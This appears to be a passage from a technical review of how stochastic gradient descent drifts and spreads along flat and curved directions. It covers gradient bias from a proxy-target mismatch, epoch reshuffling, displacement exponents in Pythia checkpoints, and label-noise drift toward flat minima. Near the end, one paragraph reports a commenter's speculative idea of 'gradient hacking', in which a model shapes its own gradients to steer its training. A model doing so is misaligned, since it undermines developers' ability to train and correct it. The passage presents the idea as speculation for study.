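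At saturation, the bias is therefore larger than the noise if T* is below about 2/(ηh), which is twice the relaxation time, or 20,000 steps in the example. Curvature also delays the point at which the bias overtakes the noise, here from 10,000 steps to about 11,000, and the delay grows without limit as T* approaches the threshold. If T* is above the threshold, the bias stays smaller than the noise however long the run.

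Bias matters most in the flattest directions, provided the run is long enough for it to build up, because its limit grows as 1/h and the limit for noise grows only as 1/√h. With h = 0.1 and the other settings unchanged, the relaxation time is 100 steps and the bias settles at 0.1, well below the noise at 0.7. With h = 0.00001, the relaxation time is a million steps, and the bias approaches 1,000 while the noise approaches about 71. If the noise variance is itself proportional to curvature, the noise settles at about the same level in every direction. The bias still settles at β/h, so the ratio of bias to noise rises faster as curvature falls.

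In the model, the proxy and the target have the same curvature. If a direction is flat for the proxy but steep for the target, the proxy's curvature still sets the relaxation time, because SGD uses only the proxy's gradients. The weights still end up around the proxy's minimum, but the gradient bias now changes with x.

### Error floors for biased gradients

Optimisation theorists usually find that a biased gradient leaves an error that stays fixed over time, and the same is true in the curved model. At the proxy's minimum, the target risk exceeds its own minimum by ½h(β/h)² = β²/(2h), and the scatter due to noise adds about ηs²/(4B). The two quantities are 0.05 and 0.025 in the worked example, and they correspond to the bias and noise terms in Ajalloeian and Stich's bound.

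A better algorithm cannot remove this floor. In *Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Loginov, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026) studied methods that use only function values, corrupted by random noise and by a fixed systematic error whose slope is at most M. For functions with curvature of at least α in every direction, they proved that the best achievable error has a part that shrinks with more evaluations and a part of order M²/α that does not. A method can guarantee an error below ε only if M is at most √(2αε), however many evaluations it uses.

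Two bowl-shaped losses show where that limit comes from. Both have curvature α, and their minima are at M/α and −M/α. Adding a slope of M to the first and −M to the second produces the same function, with its minimum halfway between. A method given only this function can't distinguish the two losses, so on at least one of them, the method's answer has a loss M²/(2α) or more above that loss's minimum.

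These results depend on curvature. The floor has α in its denominator, so it rises without limit as the flattest direction becomes flatter, and in a very flat direction it is a poor guide to the error in a run of realistic length. With the worked values and h = 0.00001, the floor is β²/(2h) = 5. After 10,000 steps the bias has moved the weights by about 10, which raises the loss by only 0.0005. The error is then one ten-thousandth of the floor and still growing roughly as the square of the number of steps.

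When the loss has no curvature to stop the drift, the boundary of a bounded region can stop it instead. Suppose any two permitted settings of the weights are at most a distance r apart, and the slopes of the proxy and the target differ by at most β. Moving from the target's best point to the proxy's best point cannot raise the proxy loss, so it can raise the target risk by at most βr, even if the loss is completely flat. Without curvature or a boundary, the drift may never stop, as in Ajalloeian and Stich's example of a bowl with straight sides.

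Developers rarely put a hard boundary around a neural network's weights. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, has a similar effect because it adds a little curvature in every direction. But with a decay coefficient of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.001, the resulting relaxation time is 10 million steps.

Ajalloeian and Stich's condition on the slope is weaker than requiring the loss to curve upward in every direction, because it allows a valley with a flat floor. A bias along that floor can move the weights any distance without raising the target risk, so a bound on the error doesn't necessarily limit how far they move.

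### Deriving the noise from the update rule

The one-dimensional model assumes noise of the same size everywhere. Ignashin and colleagues instead derive the spread of the weights from the SGD update, for minibatches drawn independently with replacement. They describe many runs at once by a probability density p over weight settings. A run is at w after the next step if it was at some v and drew a minibatch that moves it to w. Summing over all starting points and minibatches gives an exact equation for the new density in terms of the old one.

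They then expand this equation in powers of η. For a single weight, with mean slope m and minibatch slope variance D, the result up to second order is

p_new = p + η·(mp)′ + ½η²·((D + m²)p)″

where a prime means a derivative with respect to the weight. The term in η moves the density downhill and the term in η² spreads it out. Equations of this kind, which follow a probability density as it drifts and spreads, are called Fokker–Planck equations.

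The usual textbook approximation of SGD, the Langevin equation, treats training as continuous motion with random kicks. It keeps the D in the spreading term but drops the m², although both are multiplied by η². The omission is harmless when the learning rate is small compared with 1/h, but at larger rates it can change whether the weights settle at all. Suppose the curvature varies between minibatches, with mean h and variance Γ. The spread of the weights stays finite under SGD only if ηΓ < h(2 − ηh), whereas the Langevin equation predicts a finite spread whenever ηΓ < 2h. Between these two thresholds, the variance of the weights grows exponentially even though the approximation predicts that they settle. When ηh = 1, the threshold for Γ is half what the approximation predicts.

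To get a formula for each direction, Ignashin and colleagues approximate each minibatch loss by a quadratic near a critical point of the average training loss, meaning a point where its gradient is zero. Working along the eigenvectors of the average Hessian, they assume that curvature fluctuations in different directions are independent and that ηh stays below 1. They also take from experiment that the variance of the minibatch gradient is roughly γ(h + ε), with γ a constant and ε a small correction. Write q for the average squared curvature across minibatches. The variance of the weights after T steps is then

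V_T = ηγ(h + ε) · [1 − (1 − 2ηh + η²q)^T]/(2h − ηq)

If every minibatch has the same curvature, q = h², and this reduces to the variance formula of the simpler model with s²/B = γ(h + ε). It has two useful limits:

- In nearly flat directions, where ηhT is much smaller than 1, the variance grows as γη²T(h + ε), in proportion to the number of steps.
- In sharp directions it settles near ηγ/2, whatever the curvature.

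Growth in flat directions also follows the square-root law, with a small coefficient because the noise there is weak. Ignashin and colleagues point out that flat directions are so numerous that separate runs still drift noticeably apart. In an exactly flat direction, the theory predicts linear growth but does not determine its rate. The predicted growth there depends entirely on ε, which Ignashin and colleagues added so that the formula would still work at zero or negative curvature.

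The theory also leaves out bias. The critical point belongs to the same loss that supplies the gradients, so the average displacement from it shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηh per step. For a mismatched proxy, the formula describes the scatter around a mean path, which drifts as described above.

### Tests of the confined and spreading directions

Measuring flat directions accurately requires the whole Hessian, which is too large to compute for most networks, so Ignashin and colleagues used very small models for this part. One was a 386-weight classifier of handwritten digits. The other was a 960-weight version of NanoGPT, a compact language model, trained on Shakespeare's text to replace each character with its neighbour in the alphabet. They trained each model with SGD, refined it with full gradients to get close to a critical point, and started many SGD runs from there (1,000 for the digit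 classifier).

Most eigenvalues were near zero or slightly negative, but a few directions were sharp, with curvature up to about 6 in the classifier and 217 in the language model. The variance across runs grew steadily in the flat directions and levelled off in the sharp ones. The formula reproduced the relative sizes of these variances. The theory does not give a value for γ, so this comparison tests the relative sizes more than the absolute ones.

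The larger test used a NanoGPT with 6.6 million weights, trained on WikiText-2. The researchers located the 20 sharpest directions and started 50 runs at each of three learning rates (0.001, 0.005 and 0.010). They estimated γ once, from the final variance at the lowest rate, and used it to predict the results at the other two.

The final variance rose roughly in proportion to the learning rate, as predicted. The simple estimate ηγ/2 was off by up to 25% at the highest rate, but the full formula had a median error below 10% across the measurements. The Langevin approximation was within 3% of the full formula at the lowest rate but about 23% below the measured variance at the highest, which supports the extra term in the derivation.

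The variance also hardly depended on curvature, but this is a weak test because the curvatures of the 20 directions ranged only from 46.5 to 55.8. The model was also far from well trained. Its validation loss of 6.63 is equivalent to choosing among about 760 equally likely next tokens.

The larger test covered only sharp directions because the Hessian at the starting point still had negative eigenvalues, which made it impossible to test the spreading regime directly. The evidence in this work for steady growth along flat directions therefore comes from models with fewer than 1,000 weights.

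The fitted γ can still show how much less gradient bias it takes to matter in a flat direction. At a learning rate of 0.001, noise keeps the weights at a typical distance of about 0.0003 from the minimum. In a direction with curvature 50, a gradient bias of 0.015 would displace the weights by the same amount. If γ were the same in a direction with curvature 0.05, a bias of 0.000015 would be enough. That displacement would take about 20,000 steps to develop, and these runs lasted only 500 or 1,000.

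### Why reshuffling the data suppresses the noise

Ignashin and colleagues also repeated the digit experiment with SGD going through a shuffled data set without repeats within each epoch, as in most multi-epoch training. The variance across runs was much smaller, but their mean path hardly changed.

Kühn and Rosenow (2023) had already explained why in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Suppose the weights hardly change during an epoch of M minibatches. Because each example appears exactly once, the average of the minibatch gradients equals the full gradient. The M noise terms therefore sum to zero, so the other minibatches cancel the error in any one of them.

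This gives the noise in any two minibatches of the same epoch a correlation of −1/(M − 1), where M is the number of minibatches per epoch. With 1,000 minibatches, that is only about −0.001, but there are many pairs. Averaged over all positions in the epoch, the correlation between steps k apart is −(M − k)/(M(M − 1)). These values sum to −½ over k from 1 to M − 1, and at that sum the accumulated noise stops growing.

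In a flat direction without momentum, the variance of the accumulated noise after k steps of an epoch is σ²k(M − k)/(M − 1), where M is the number of minibatches per epoch and σ² is the noise variance of a single step. This variance rises until the middle of the epoch and returns to zero at the end. Its average is about Mσ²/6, which agrees with Kühn and Rosenow's result for flat directions. With M = 1,000, noise typically moves the weights about 13σ along the flat direction, regardless of the number of epochs. With independent minibatches, the distance would be about 141σ after 20 epochs.

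Curvature makes the cancellation less important. If the relaxation time is shorter than about a third of an epoch, each error fades before later steps in the epoch can cancel it, and the variance is close to that of independent noise. In flatter directions, the cancellation limits the variance well before curvature does. Kühn and Rosenow derive a crossover curvature of 3/(ηM) without momentum, and a momentum coefficient of 0.9 lowers it by a factor of 10.

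The theory was tested on LeNet, a small image classifier with about 137,000 weights. After 100 epochs of training, the weights were tracked for 20 more epochs (20,000 steps) along the 5,000 directions of highest curvature. The correlations between noise terms were too weak to see in any single direction, but their average over all 5,000 closely matched the prediction. In directions with curvature below the crossover, the variance of the weights grew as curvature to the power 1.08, close to the predicted power of 1. In sharper directions, the variance was roughly constant, as the theory for independent noise predicts.

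Reshuffling doesn't change the bias, because every epoch repeats the same average push. If the noise stays at about σ√(M/6), the drift from a bias of b per step exceeds it after roughly √(MT*/6) steps, provided this is longer than an epoch. With M = 1,000 and T* = 1,000,000, this is only about 13,000 steps. By reducing the noise, reshuffling therefore makes a persistent bias in a flat direction show up much earlier.

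In the LeNet experiment, the weights kept moving almost linearly throughout the 20 epochs, fast enough that Kühn and Rosenow had to subtract the mean velocity before analysing the noise. Their training included a penalty on large weights, but at their settings it would take around a million steps to halt a drift. Nothing links this movement to a mismatch with the target. The network already classified every training image correctly, but the usual classification loss can keep falling after that as the network becomes more confident, which may have kept the weights moving. The velocity varied more over longer periods, so the movement may not stay linear.

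The cancellation requires each example to return in every epoch and its gradient to stay nearly the same throughout the epoch. Single-pass training meets neither condition. Relative to the average gradient over the data distribution, each minibatch is a fresh sample, so the errors do not cancel and their variance grows as Tσ². Relative to the training set's average gradient, the errors would cancel only at the end of the pass, but by then the weights have gone from untrained to trained, and the gradients of late examples no longer offset those of early ones.

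Other kinds of training break one of the conditions for cancellation. A high learning rate can change the weights too much within an epoch. Reinforcement learning draws new answers from the model at every step, so the errors are new even when the prompts repeat. Random changes to the training images also produce new errors on each pass. When cancellation does work, it removes only the error relative to the training set. The sampling error of the data set itself remains as a bias, and the drift it causes grows with every pass.

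### Measured displacement exponents

Researchers began measuring how far weights travel during training well before these explanations were available. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* recounts that Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry reported in 2017 that a network's distance from its initial weights grew as the logarithm of the number of steps early in training. This is much slower than a random walk, whose distance grows tenfold between step 100 and step 10,000 while the logarithm only doubles.

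Later measurements mostly found power laws, called anomalous diffusion when the displacement exponent differs from 1. The slow late regime that Chen and colleagues found, with an exponent of 0.78, persisted when they extended training from 500 to 5,000 epochs. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* trained five standard image classifiers for 10 more epochs each after they had finished training on ImageNet. The classifiers' weights kept moving in steps of nearly constant length.

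The squared distance the weights moved grew as a power of the number of steps, and the exponent depended on the training settings. In ResNet-18, changing the learning rate, batch size or momentum was enough to move the exponent above or below 1. A higher learning rate lowered it, even though the weights took larger steps.

*The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* explains this by comparing each direction to a mass on a spring, where momentum provides the inertia and curvature acts as the spring. In a sharp direction the weights oscillate, so successive movements partly cancel and the exponent of the power law for distance falls. In a flat direction friction dominates, so movements persist for longer and the exponent rises. At the default settings, the behaviour changes at a curvature of about 26 if weight decay is small. A higher learning rate makes more directions oscillate. The explanation assumes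 that SGD has settled around one minimum, where the spread of the weights is finite, so the power law can hold only for a limited time before the distance levels off.

Even without oscillation, a mixture of curvatures can make the total squared displacement grow with an exponent below 1, because at any moment some directions have saturated while others are still spreading. If the noise variance is proportional to curvature and the number of directions per unit of curvature falls off as h^(−1.78), the total grows as T^0.78, the same exponent that Chen and colleagues measured late in training. Ordinary noise could therefore explain their measurement, but the match doesn't prove that it does, since a different distribution of curvatures would give a different exponent.

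*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) gives another explanation, comparing late training to diffusion through a porous material, where the weights spend a long time in pockets of low loss with few ways out. It does not treat the minimum as a quadratic bowl. In this theory, the displacement exponent is the spectral dimension, which describes how quickly SGD reaches new low-loss settings, divided by the local learning coefficient, which describes how quickly the volume of such settings shrinks as the permitted loss falls. As the exponent approaches zero, the limit is logarithmic growth like that reported in 2017. The theory assumes a bounded weight space and batches large enough that sampling noise does not dominate, so it may not apply to the noisiest runs.

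These competing explanations make it hard to identify bias from an exponent alone. Under a constant bias with curvature, the exponent starts at 2 and falls towards 0 as the weights approach the proxy's minimum. After about 1.26 relaxation times it passes through 1, the value for a random walk, even without noise. An exponent near 1 in a single stretch of training could therefore come from bias alone, noise alone or both.

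### Weights and outputs in language models

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, measured displacement late in the training of Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints. Using checkpoints from step 120,000 to step 130,000, they tracked the squared distance between the weights and the squared distance between the centred log-probabilities that the models assigned to 10,000 texts. The second distance is proportional to an estimate of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two models' output distributions differ.

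| Model size (parameters) | Exponent for weights | Exponent for outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.1 | 0.15 |
| 1 billion | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.92 | 0.33 |

The weights moved much like a random walk, while the outputs changed far more slowly. When the number of steps grows tenfold, the squared distance grows by a factor of about 8 for the weights (an exponent of 0.9) but only 1.6 for the outputs (an exponent of 0.2). Kishino and colleagues suggest that this happens because many different weight settings produce the same outputs. For example, swapping two hidden units doesn't change what the network computes.

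A division between sharp and flat directions would produce a similar pattern. Movement along sharp directions strongly affects the outputs, but it could saturate within the first 1,000 steps, the interval between checkpoints. It would then add a roughly constant amount to the KL divergence, while the weights kept spreading along flat directions, which hardly affect the outputs. The measurements can't distinguish this explanation from the one based on symmetry because they don't cover movement within those 1,000 steps.

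The exponent for outputs rises steadily with model size across five models from one family. These are too few to establish a trend, but if the pattern continued, the outputs of larger models would level off less completely.

The drift could still be harmful even though outputs on these texts were stable. The texts came from the Pile, Pythia's training data, and directions that are flat for that data may be steep in other domains, which Kishino and colleagues did not examine.

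## How zero-mean noise can produce a steady drift

If the loss is exactly quadratic, zero-mean noise scatters the weights around a path without shifting the path. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) proves that, with independent Gaussian noise, the average position over many SGD runs at every step is the position that gradient descent would reach without noise.

Neural network losses are not quadratic, so their curvature changes from place to place. If the walls of a valley get steeper or gentler along its length, noise that bounces the weights against the walls also pushes them along the floor. This drift has the same direction in every run, so it accumulates like a bias even though every minibatch gradient is unbiased.

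### A valley whose walls change

The simplest example has two weights, x and y, and the loss

L(x, y) = ½λ(x)y²

The loss is zero wherever y = 0, so that line is the floor of a valley and every point on it fits the data equally well. The curvature across the valley, λ(x), varies with the position x along it. The slope of the loss is λ(x)y across the valley and ½λ′(x)y² along it, where λ′ is the rate at which the curvature changes with x.

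Suppose the gradient noise acts only on y, with standard deviation s and a batch size of 1. Then y behaves like the weight in the one-dimensional model with curvature, and the mean of y² settles near ηs²/(2λ(x)). The sign of y is random, but x responds to y², which is positive on both sides of the floor. The average movement of x per step is therefore

−η · ½λ′(x) · ηs²/(2λ(x)) = −η²s²λ′(x)/(4λ(x))

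The minus sign means that x moves towards lower curvature. On either wall, the direction of steepest descent points partly along the valley, towards where the walls are gentler. So each time noise pushes the weights up a wall, they also move slightly in that direction as they descend.

In this example, x drifts even though the noise never acts on it directly. The noise in y changes where SGD evaluates later gradients, and those gradients, though correct at those points, differ from those in a noiseless run. Adding up the per-step errors in x would predict no drift, because each error is zero. The split into bias and noise describes one step at fixed weights, so it isn't enough to predict how far the weights travel over many steps.

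For a numerical case, take λ(x) = 1 + x², so the valley is gentlest at x = 0, and start at x = 2, where the curvature is 5. With s = 1, the formulas give:

| Learning rate | Relaxation time of y at the start (steps) | Drift of x per step at the start | Steps for x to move from 2 to 1 | Scatter between runs on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.00002 | 44,000 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 0.0000002 | 4.4 million | 0.013 |
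| 0.0001 | 2,000 | 0.000000002 | 440 million | 0.004 |

The scatter between runs is small because the fast fluctuations in y² average out. For these fluctuations, the formula for correlated noise gives a crossover at about 2/(ηλ) steps, which is 40 in the first row. After a few hundred steps, the movement of x is almost entirely systematic.

### Why the drift takes about 1/η² steps

The typical size of y is proportional to √η, so y² and the slope it creates along the valley are proportional to η. Each SGD step multiplies that slope by η, so the drift per step is of order η², compared with order η for an ordinary gradient bias. Drifting a fixed distance therefore takes on the order of 1/η² steps.

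With a batch of B examples, the noise causes the same drift in x as a gradient bias of ηs²λ′/(4Bλ). At the start of the example, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of one, this equivalent bias is 0.002. Making the batch ten times larger or the learning rate ten times smaller reduces it by a factor of ten. Neither change affects a mismatch between the proxy loss and the target risk.

Noise that acts directly on x spreads the weights on the same time scale as the drift. Over 1/η² steps, a random walk with steps of size ηs covers a distance of about s, whatever the learning rate. In the example, if the noise were equally strong along and across the valley, it would scatter x by about 2 in the time the drift takes to move x by 1, ignoring the drift's effect on the scatter. The drift is easy to see only if the noise along the valley is much weaker than the noise across it. Real minibatch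 noise usually has this pattern because its variance rises with curvature.

Reshuffling the data hardly weakens the drift. Kühn and Rosenow found that reshuffling suppresses scatter only in directions whose relaxation time is longer than about a third of an epoch. The drift along a valley comes from scatter across its steep walls, where the weights relax much faster than that.

The scatter that Ignashin and colleagues measured in NanoGPT can be used to roughly estimate the drift in a network. At a learning rate of 0.001, noise kept the weights about 0.0003 from the minimum in each sharp direction, so the mean square displacement was about 9 × 10⁻⁸. If moving one unit along a flat direction lowers the total curvature of the sharp directions by 1,000, which is about the sum over the 20 sharpest, the average slope along the flat direction is ½ × 1,000 × 9 × 10⁻⁸ = 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. At this learning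 rate, a million steps then move the weights by about 0.045. The 1,000 is a guess, and the estimated drift is proportional to it.

### Drift along the set of zero-loss solutions

Networks with more weights than training examples usually have many settings that fit the training data perfectly, and these settings form connected surfaces in weight space. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* that SGD can keep moving along such a surface after the training error reaches zero. The process named in the title is the random motion of y in the example, in which noise pushes a weight around and a restoring force pulls it back.

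The theorem covers squared loss and a model whose outputs have bounded derivatives up to third order. It also requires label noise, a fresh random error with mean zero that the developer adds to the correct answer at each step. SGD starts close to a parameter setting with zero training error. If, to first order, SGD can reduce the average squared gradient of the model's outputs without raising the training error, it moves away from that setting and reduces this average. Otherwise it stays nearby for the time the theorem covers. At zero training error, the average squared gradient is proportional to the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures of the loss.

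The proof covers only the beginning of the drift. It guarantees a movement of order η^0.4 within η^(−1.6) steps. For a learning rate of 0.001, that is a distance of about 0.06 in 63,000 steps, up to constants, while the full time scale of 1/η² is a million steps.

In one experiment, Blanc and colleagues tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements. Training error fell quickly to zero with or without label noise. The error on new measurements stayed high without label noise but fell to zero with it, over a much longer period that grew as 1/η², where η is the learning rate.

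Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, followed the drift further. They proved that SGD with label noise behaves like gradient descent on the training loss plus a penalty. If the label errors have variance v, the penalty has strength ηv/B, and a direction with curvature h contributes

−ln(1 − ηh/2)/(2η)

to it. For small ηh this is close to h/4, so the penalty is a quarter of the trace. It rises faster than that when the learning rate is large. At ηh = 1 it is 39% above h/4, and at ηh = 1.8, near the limit of stability, it is about 2.6 times h/4. Large learning rates therefore push hardest against the sharpest directions. Momentum of 0.9 also strengthens the penalty tenfold.

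The theorem assumes that:

- the model's outputs are smooth functions of its weights
- the learning rate stays a fixed margin below the stability limit
- the loss is not too flat around its minima
- training starts near a solution with almost zero loss.

The result guarantees that SGD will at some point come close to a stationary point of the penalised loss, where the slope of that loss is nearly zero. It does not guarantee that SGD will stay there, or that the point is the flattest available.

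Damian and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, without weight decay or data augmentation. They started from two solutions that classified every training image correctly but did badly on new ones. Gradient descent on the whole data set produced the first, which had a test accuracy of 76%. For the second, which had a test accuracy of 48%, they trained the network to memorise random labels and then trained it on the true ones. They then trained from each solution with batches of 256, flipping each label with probability 0.2.

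Training from the 76% solution raised test accuracy to the level that ordinary minibatch SGD reaches from a random start. Training from the 48% solution brought it within one percentage point of that level. In the median of three runs, the trace of the Hessian fell as accuracy rose. This supports the theory but does not prove that lower curvature improved accuracy, because training also changed much else about the network.

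According to Damian and colleagues, ordinary minibatch SGD would have stayed at both starting points. If a model fits every example exactly, each example's gradient is zero, so the choice of minibatch adds no noise to drive the drift. Label noise keeps the gradients from vanishing. Blanc and colleagues point out that conflicting labels for the same input have the same effect without any deliberate noise. Text contains many such conflicts, since the same words can have different continuations.

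### A general theory for small learning rates

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, derived the drift over the full 1/η² steps for any pattern of noise. To separate the slow movement along the floor from the fast bouncing between the walls, they track the point on the floor that the weights would reach by flowing downhill without noise. Flowing downhill does not change this point, so only the noise can move it.

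As the learning rate η shrinks, the distribution of the weights after T/η² steps approaches that of a random process on the floor of the valley. Noise along the floor makes this process diffuse. Noise across the valley adds no scatter in the limit, but it does produce a steady push along the floor, as in the two-variable example. Any correlation between the two kinds of noise adds another push.

The direction of the drift depends on how the noise varies with curvature. If the noise has the same size everywhere, the drift lowers the sum of the logarithms of the curvatures, as the factor λ′/λ in the example suggests. Li and colleagues print a coefficient of ½ for this case, but their general theorem gives ¼, which agrees with the example. Under label noise, the variance of the gradient noise across the valley is proportional to the curvature, s² = cλ, so the drift in the example becomes −η²cλ′/4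 and lowers the curvature itself. This agrees with Blanc and colleagues and with the small-η limit of Damian and colleagues' penalty.

The theorem assumes a smooth loss whose minima form a smooth surface, and the loss must curve in the same number of directions at every point on that surface. Downhill paths that start near the surface must lead to it, and the limiting process must stay in the region where they do. The result is exact only as the learning rate approaches zero. Li and colleagues leave momentum and Adam, the optimiser used to train many language models, to later work.

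In one case, the drift improves the model. The task is to learn a linear rule with d coefficients, of which only κ are nonzero, using a model that represents each coefficient as a difference of two squares. With label noise and a small enough learning rate, SGD finds the correct rule from a number of examples proportional to κ ln d. For 10 nonzero coefficients among 10,000, κ ln d is about 92.

Gradient descent without noise, started from very large weights, needs a number of examples proportional to d. With 100 examples in the same case, its expected error would be at least 99% of the error from always predicting zero. Gradient descent can fit the training data perfectly with or without noise, but with noise it then moves along the zero-loss surface to a rule with few nonzero coefficients.

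Damian and colleagues show that for general noise the penalty can change as the weights move, so no single function decreases throughout training. They give an example in which minibatch SGD circles forever. Such noise causes a steady drift at each point but no net movement over many circuits.

### When the valley floor slopes

When the loss's floor is perfectly level, even a tiny push can move the weights along it. *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions* (Yang, Tang and Tu, 2022) studied the same two-variable loss, then added a slight tilt to the floor.

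The level-floor calculation assumes that the noise has constant strength Δ across the valley and is weaker along it by a factor κ, which here measures how uneven the noise is. It also assumes that y settles much faster than x moves. The weights then spread out as if the loss contained an extra term, ½Δ(κ − 1) ln λ(x), which is lower where the valley is flatter.

When κ = 1, the extra term vanishes and the weights are equally likely to be at any point on the floor itself. They are still more likely to be around a flatter stretch of floor, because it is wider and holds more of the probability around it. Integrating Yang and colleagues' distribution over y gives a probability per unit length proportional to λ^(−κ/2) at each x. A stretch with a quarter of the curvature therefore holds twice as much probability over the same length if κ = 1, and about 1,000 times as much if κ = 10.

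In the tilted valley, the lowest point was at x = 0, with curvature 8 across the valley, and the flattest points were at x = 1 and x = −1, with curvature 7. Yang and colleagues generated minibatch noise by shifting the whole loss surface at random, which makes the noise larger in sharper directions. The outcome depended on the product of the learning rate and the noise strength:

- Below about 0.0005, SGD settled at the sharper point with the lowest loss.
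- Above that threshold, it settled at flatter points with a higher loss, and more noise got it there faster.
- Far above it, training diverged, because the noise carried the weights to places where the curvature was too high for the learning rate.

Near the threshold, where the slope of the floor and the push from the noise almost balance, the weights took much longer to settle.

A slope in the loss can therefore stop the drift. In the earlier example with λ(x) = 1 + x², a slope of 0.002 towards higher x would stop it at x = 2 if the learning rate were 0.01. The gap between proxy and target can have a larger effect than the noise too. For the reward model that slightly overvalued long answers, it produced a gradient bias of 0.02, ten times the push from the noise in this example. These numbers are invented, and which of the two is larger in a real network depends on how quickly the curvature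 changes.

### Noise that varies from place to place

In the valley, noise produces a drift even if its size is the same everywhere. Noise that is larger in some places than in others has a different effect. johnswentworth (2021) argued in *SGD's Bias*, an AI Alignment Forum post, that such noise makes SGD drift towards regions where the gradients of different examples vary less.

He compares SGD to a grain of pollen in water that is warmer on one side. In the warm water, molecules knock the grain about quickly and it soon leaves. In the cold water it moves slowly and takes longer to leave, so it spends more of its time there. If the gradient noise has standard deviation s(x) at position x, his equation contains a drift of

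−½η²(s²)′/B

per step, where (s²)′ is the rate at which the noise variance changes with x. This is of order η², like the drift in the valley, but it does not need the loss to have any curvature.

Steven Byrnes objected in a comment that particles do not always accumulate where they move slowly. Air molecules that wander into a pile of rocks have trouble getting out, yet the air between the rocks is no denser than the air in the room. If the temperature is the same everywhere, thermodynamics requires the concentration to be too. He suspected that only temperature differences produce the effect, and he wondered whether it matters if the size of a random step depends on where the step starts or where it ends.

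In reply, johnswentworth described a walker on a row of positions who is equally likely to step left or right, but whose rate of leaving can differ between positions. In the long run, the flow between neighbouring positions must balance, so the probability of being at a position is inversely proportional to the rate of leaving it. For example, the walker is half as likely to be at a position it leaves twice as fast. The rock pile is different because molecules enter it no faster than they leave it. Byrnes accepted this explanation.

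Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021) note in *Power-law escape rate of SGD* that the noise in an SGD update depends on the weights at the start of the step, not at the end. SGD therefore resembles johnswentworth's walker more than the air in the rock pile.

The word "drift" is still misleading here, because without a slope in the loss, every step has mean zero wherever it starts, so the average position over all runs does not move. In the same exchange, johnswentworth conceded that the noise may make movement in one direction more likely without shifting the average. He compared this to a gambler who maximises expected winnings on every bet and almost surely goes broke, even though his expected fortune keeps growing.

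When noise is proportional to a weight's distance from zero, the typical run can end far from the average. Suppose a weight starts at 1 and each step multiplies it by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average across runs stays at 1, but one step up and one step down together multiply the weight by 0.99. After 1,000 steps, the typical value is therefore about 0.007, and about 95% of runs end below 1. A few runs with very large values keep the average at 1.

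Averaging over repeated runs would therefore miss an effect that most of them share. Developers usually train a large model only once, so the typical outcome may matter more to them than the average. In the valley, by contrast, the average moves too, and nearly every run moves with it.

Mori and colleagues also give a reason to expect the effect to be weak along flat directions. For squared loss near a minimum, they derive that the covariance of the minibatch noise is approximately 2LH/B, where L is the current loss, H is the Hessian at the minimum, and B is the batch size. The derivation assumes that the size of an example's error is uncorrelated with how sensitive the model's output on that example is to the weights. The noise then shrinks as the loss falls, so part of the drift toward lower noise adds to ordinary descent. The formula gives no noise along an exactly flat direction, and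 without that noise SGD cannot spread along the direction to reach regions with less noise.

Their main result is that sudden escapes from one minimum to another also favour flat minima. The escape rate falls as a power of the ratio between the loss at the pass out of the valley and the loss at the bottom. With n curved directions and curvature h along the escape route, the power is B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2. Suppose the loss at the pass is twice the loss at the bottom, B/(ηh) = 10 and n = 2. The ratio then reduces the escape rate by a factor of about 1,000, or only 32 if the curvature along the route is doubled. As the learning rate shrinks, escapes become exponentially rare, whereas the time needed to drift along a valley grows only as 1/η².

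*SGD's Bias* presents no experiments, and johnswentworth said he had little evidence about what the low-noise regions contain, though he suspected they contain models with a modular structure. A commenter, adamShimi, raised gradient hacking, a hypothetical in which a model influences its own training. A model that made its gradient nearly the same for every example would be in a low-noise region, so SGD might favour it. This is speculative, and the weak noise in flat directions counts against a strong effect.

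### Single-pass training

Most of the evidence that noise improves models comes from training that repeats data many times. Language model pretraining usually uses most of its text only once. Vyas and colleagues tested whether the noisier gradients from small batches still help when data isn't repeated.

They trained three kinds of model, each on a large data set and on a small subset that the model saw repeatedly:

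| Model | Data for the single-pass setting | Data for the repeated setting |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | CIFAR-5m, 5 million synthetic images | 50,000 images |
| ConvNeXt-T (images) | ImageNet, 10 passes with random changes to the images | 128,000 images |
| GPT-2-small (text, 124 million parameters) | C4, a collection of web text | about 100 million tokens |

The experiments compared batch sizes after equal numbers of steps, so that differences in compute per step would not obscure the effect of the noise. With repeated data, large batches often did better at first but then levelled off at a worse loss than small ones. With a single pass through the data, large batches did consistently better, averaged over at least four runs. The ImageNet runs only approximate a single pass, because they use each photograph ten times.

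Over the same number of steps, training with a larger batch also uses more data. If the data set is small, the data are repeated more often, which may explain part of the small-batch advantage in the repeated setting. In a single pass, the larger batch provides more new examples, and their benefit might hide a modest benefit of noise.

Vyas and colleagues ran an experiment that deals with this problem better. They trained GPT-2-small with a batch size of 64 for 2,880 steps, 60% of the run, and then raised the batch size to 512. The loss dropped sharply and then followed almost the same curve as that of a model trained with large batches throughout, shifted in time. If the noise had taken the small-batch model to a different and better region, its later progress should have differed from the large-batch model's. It appears to have followed the same path more slowly.

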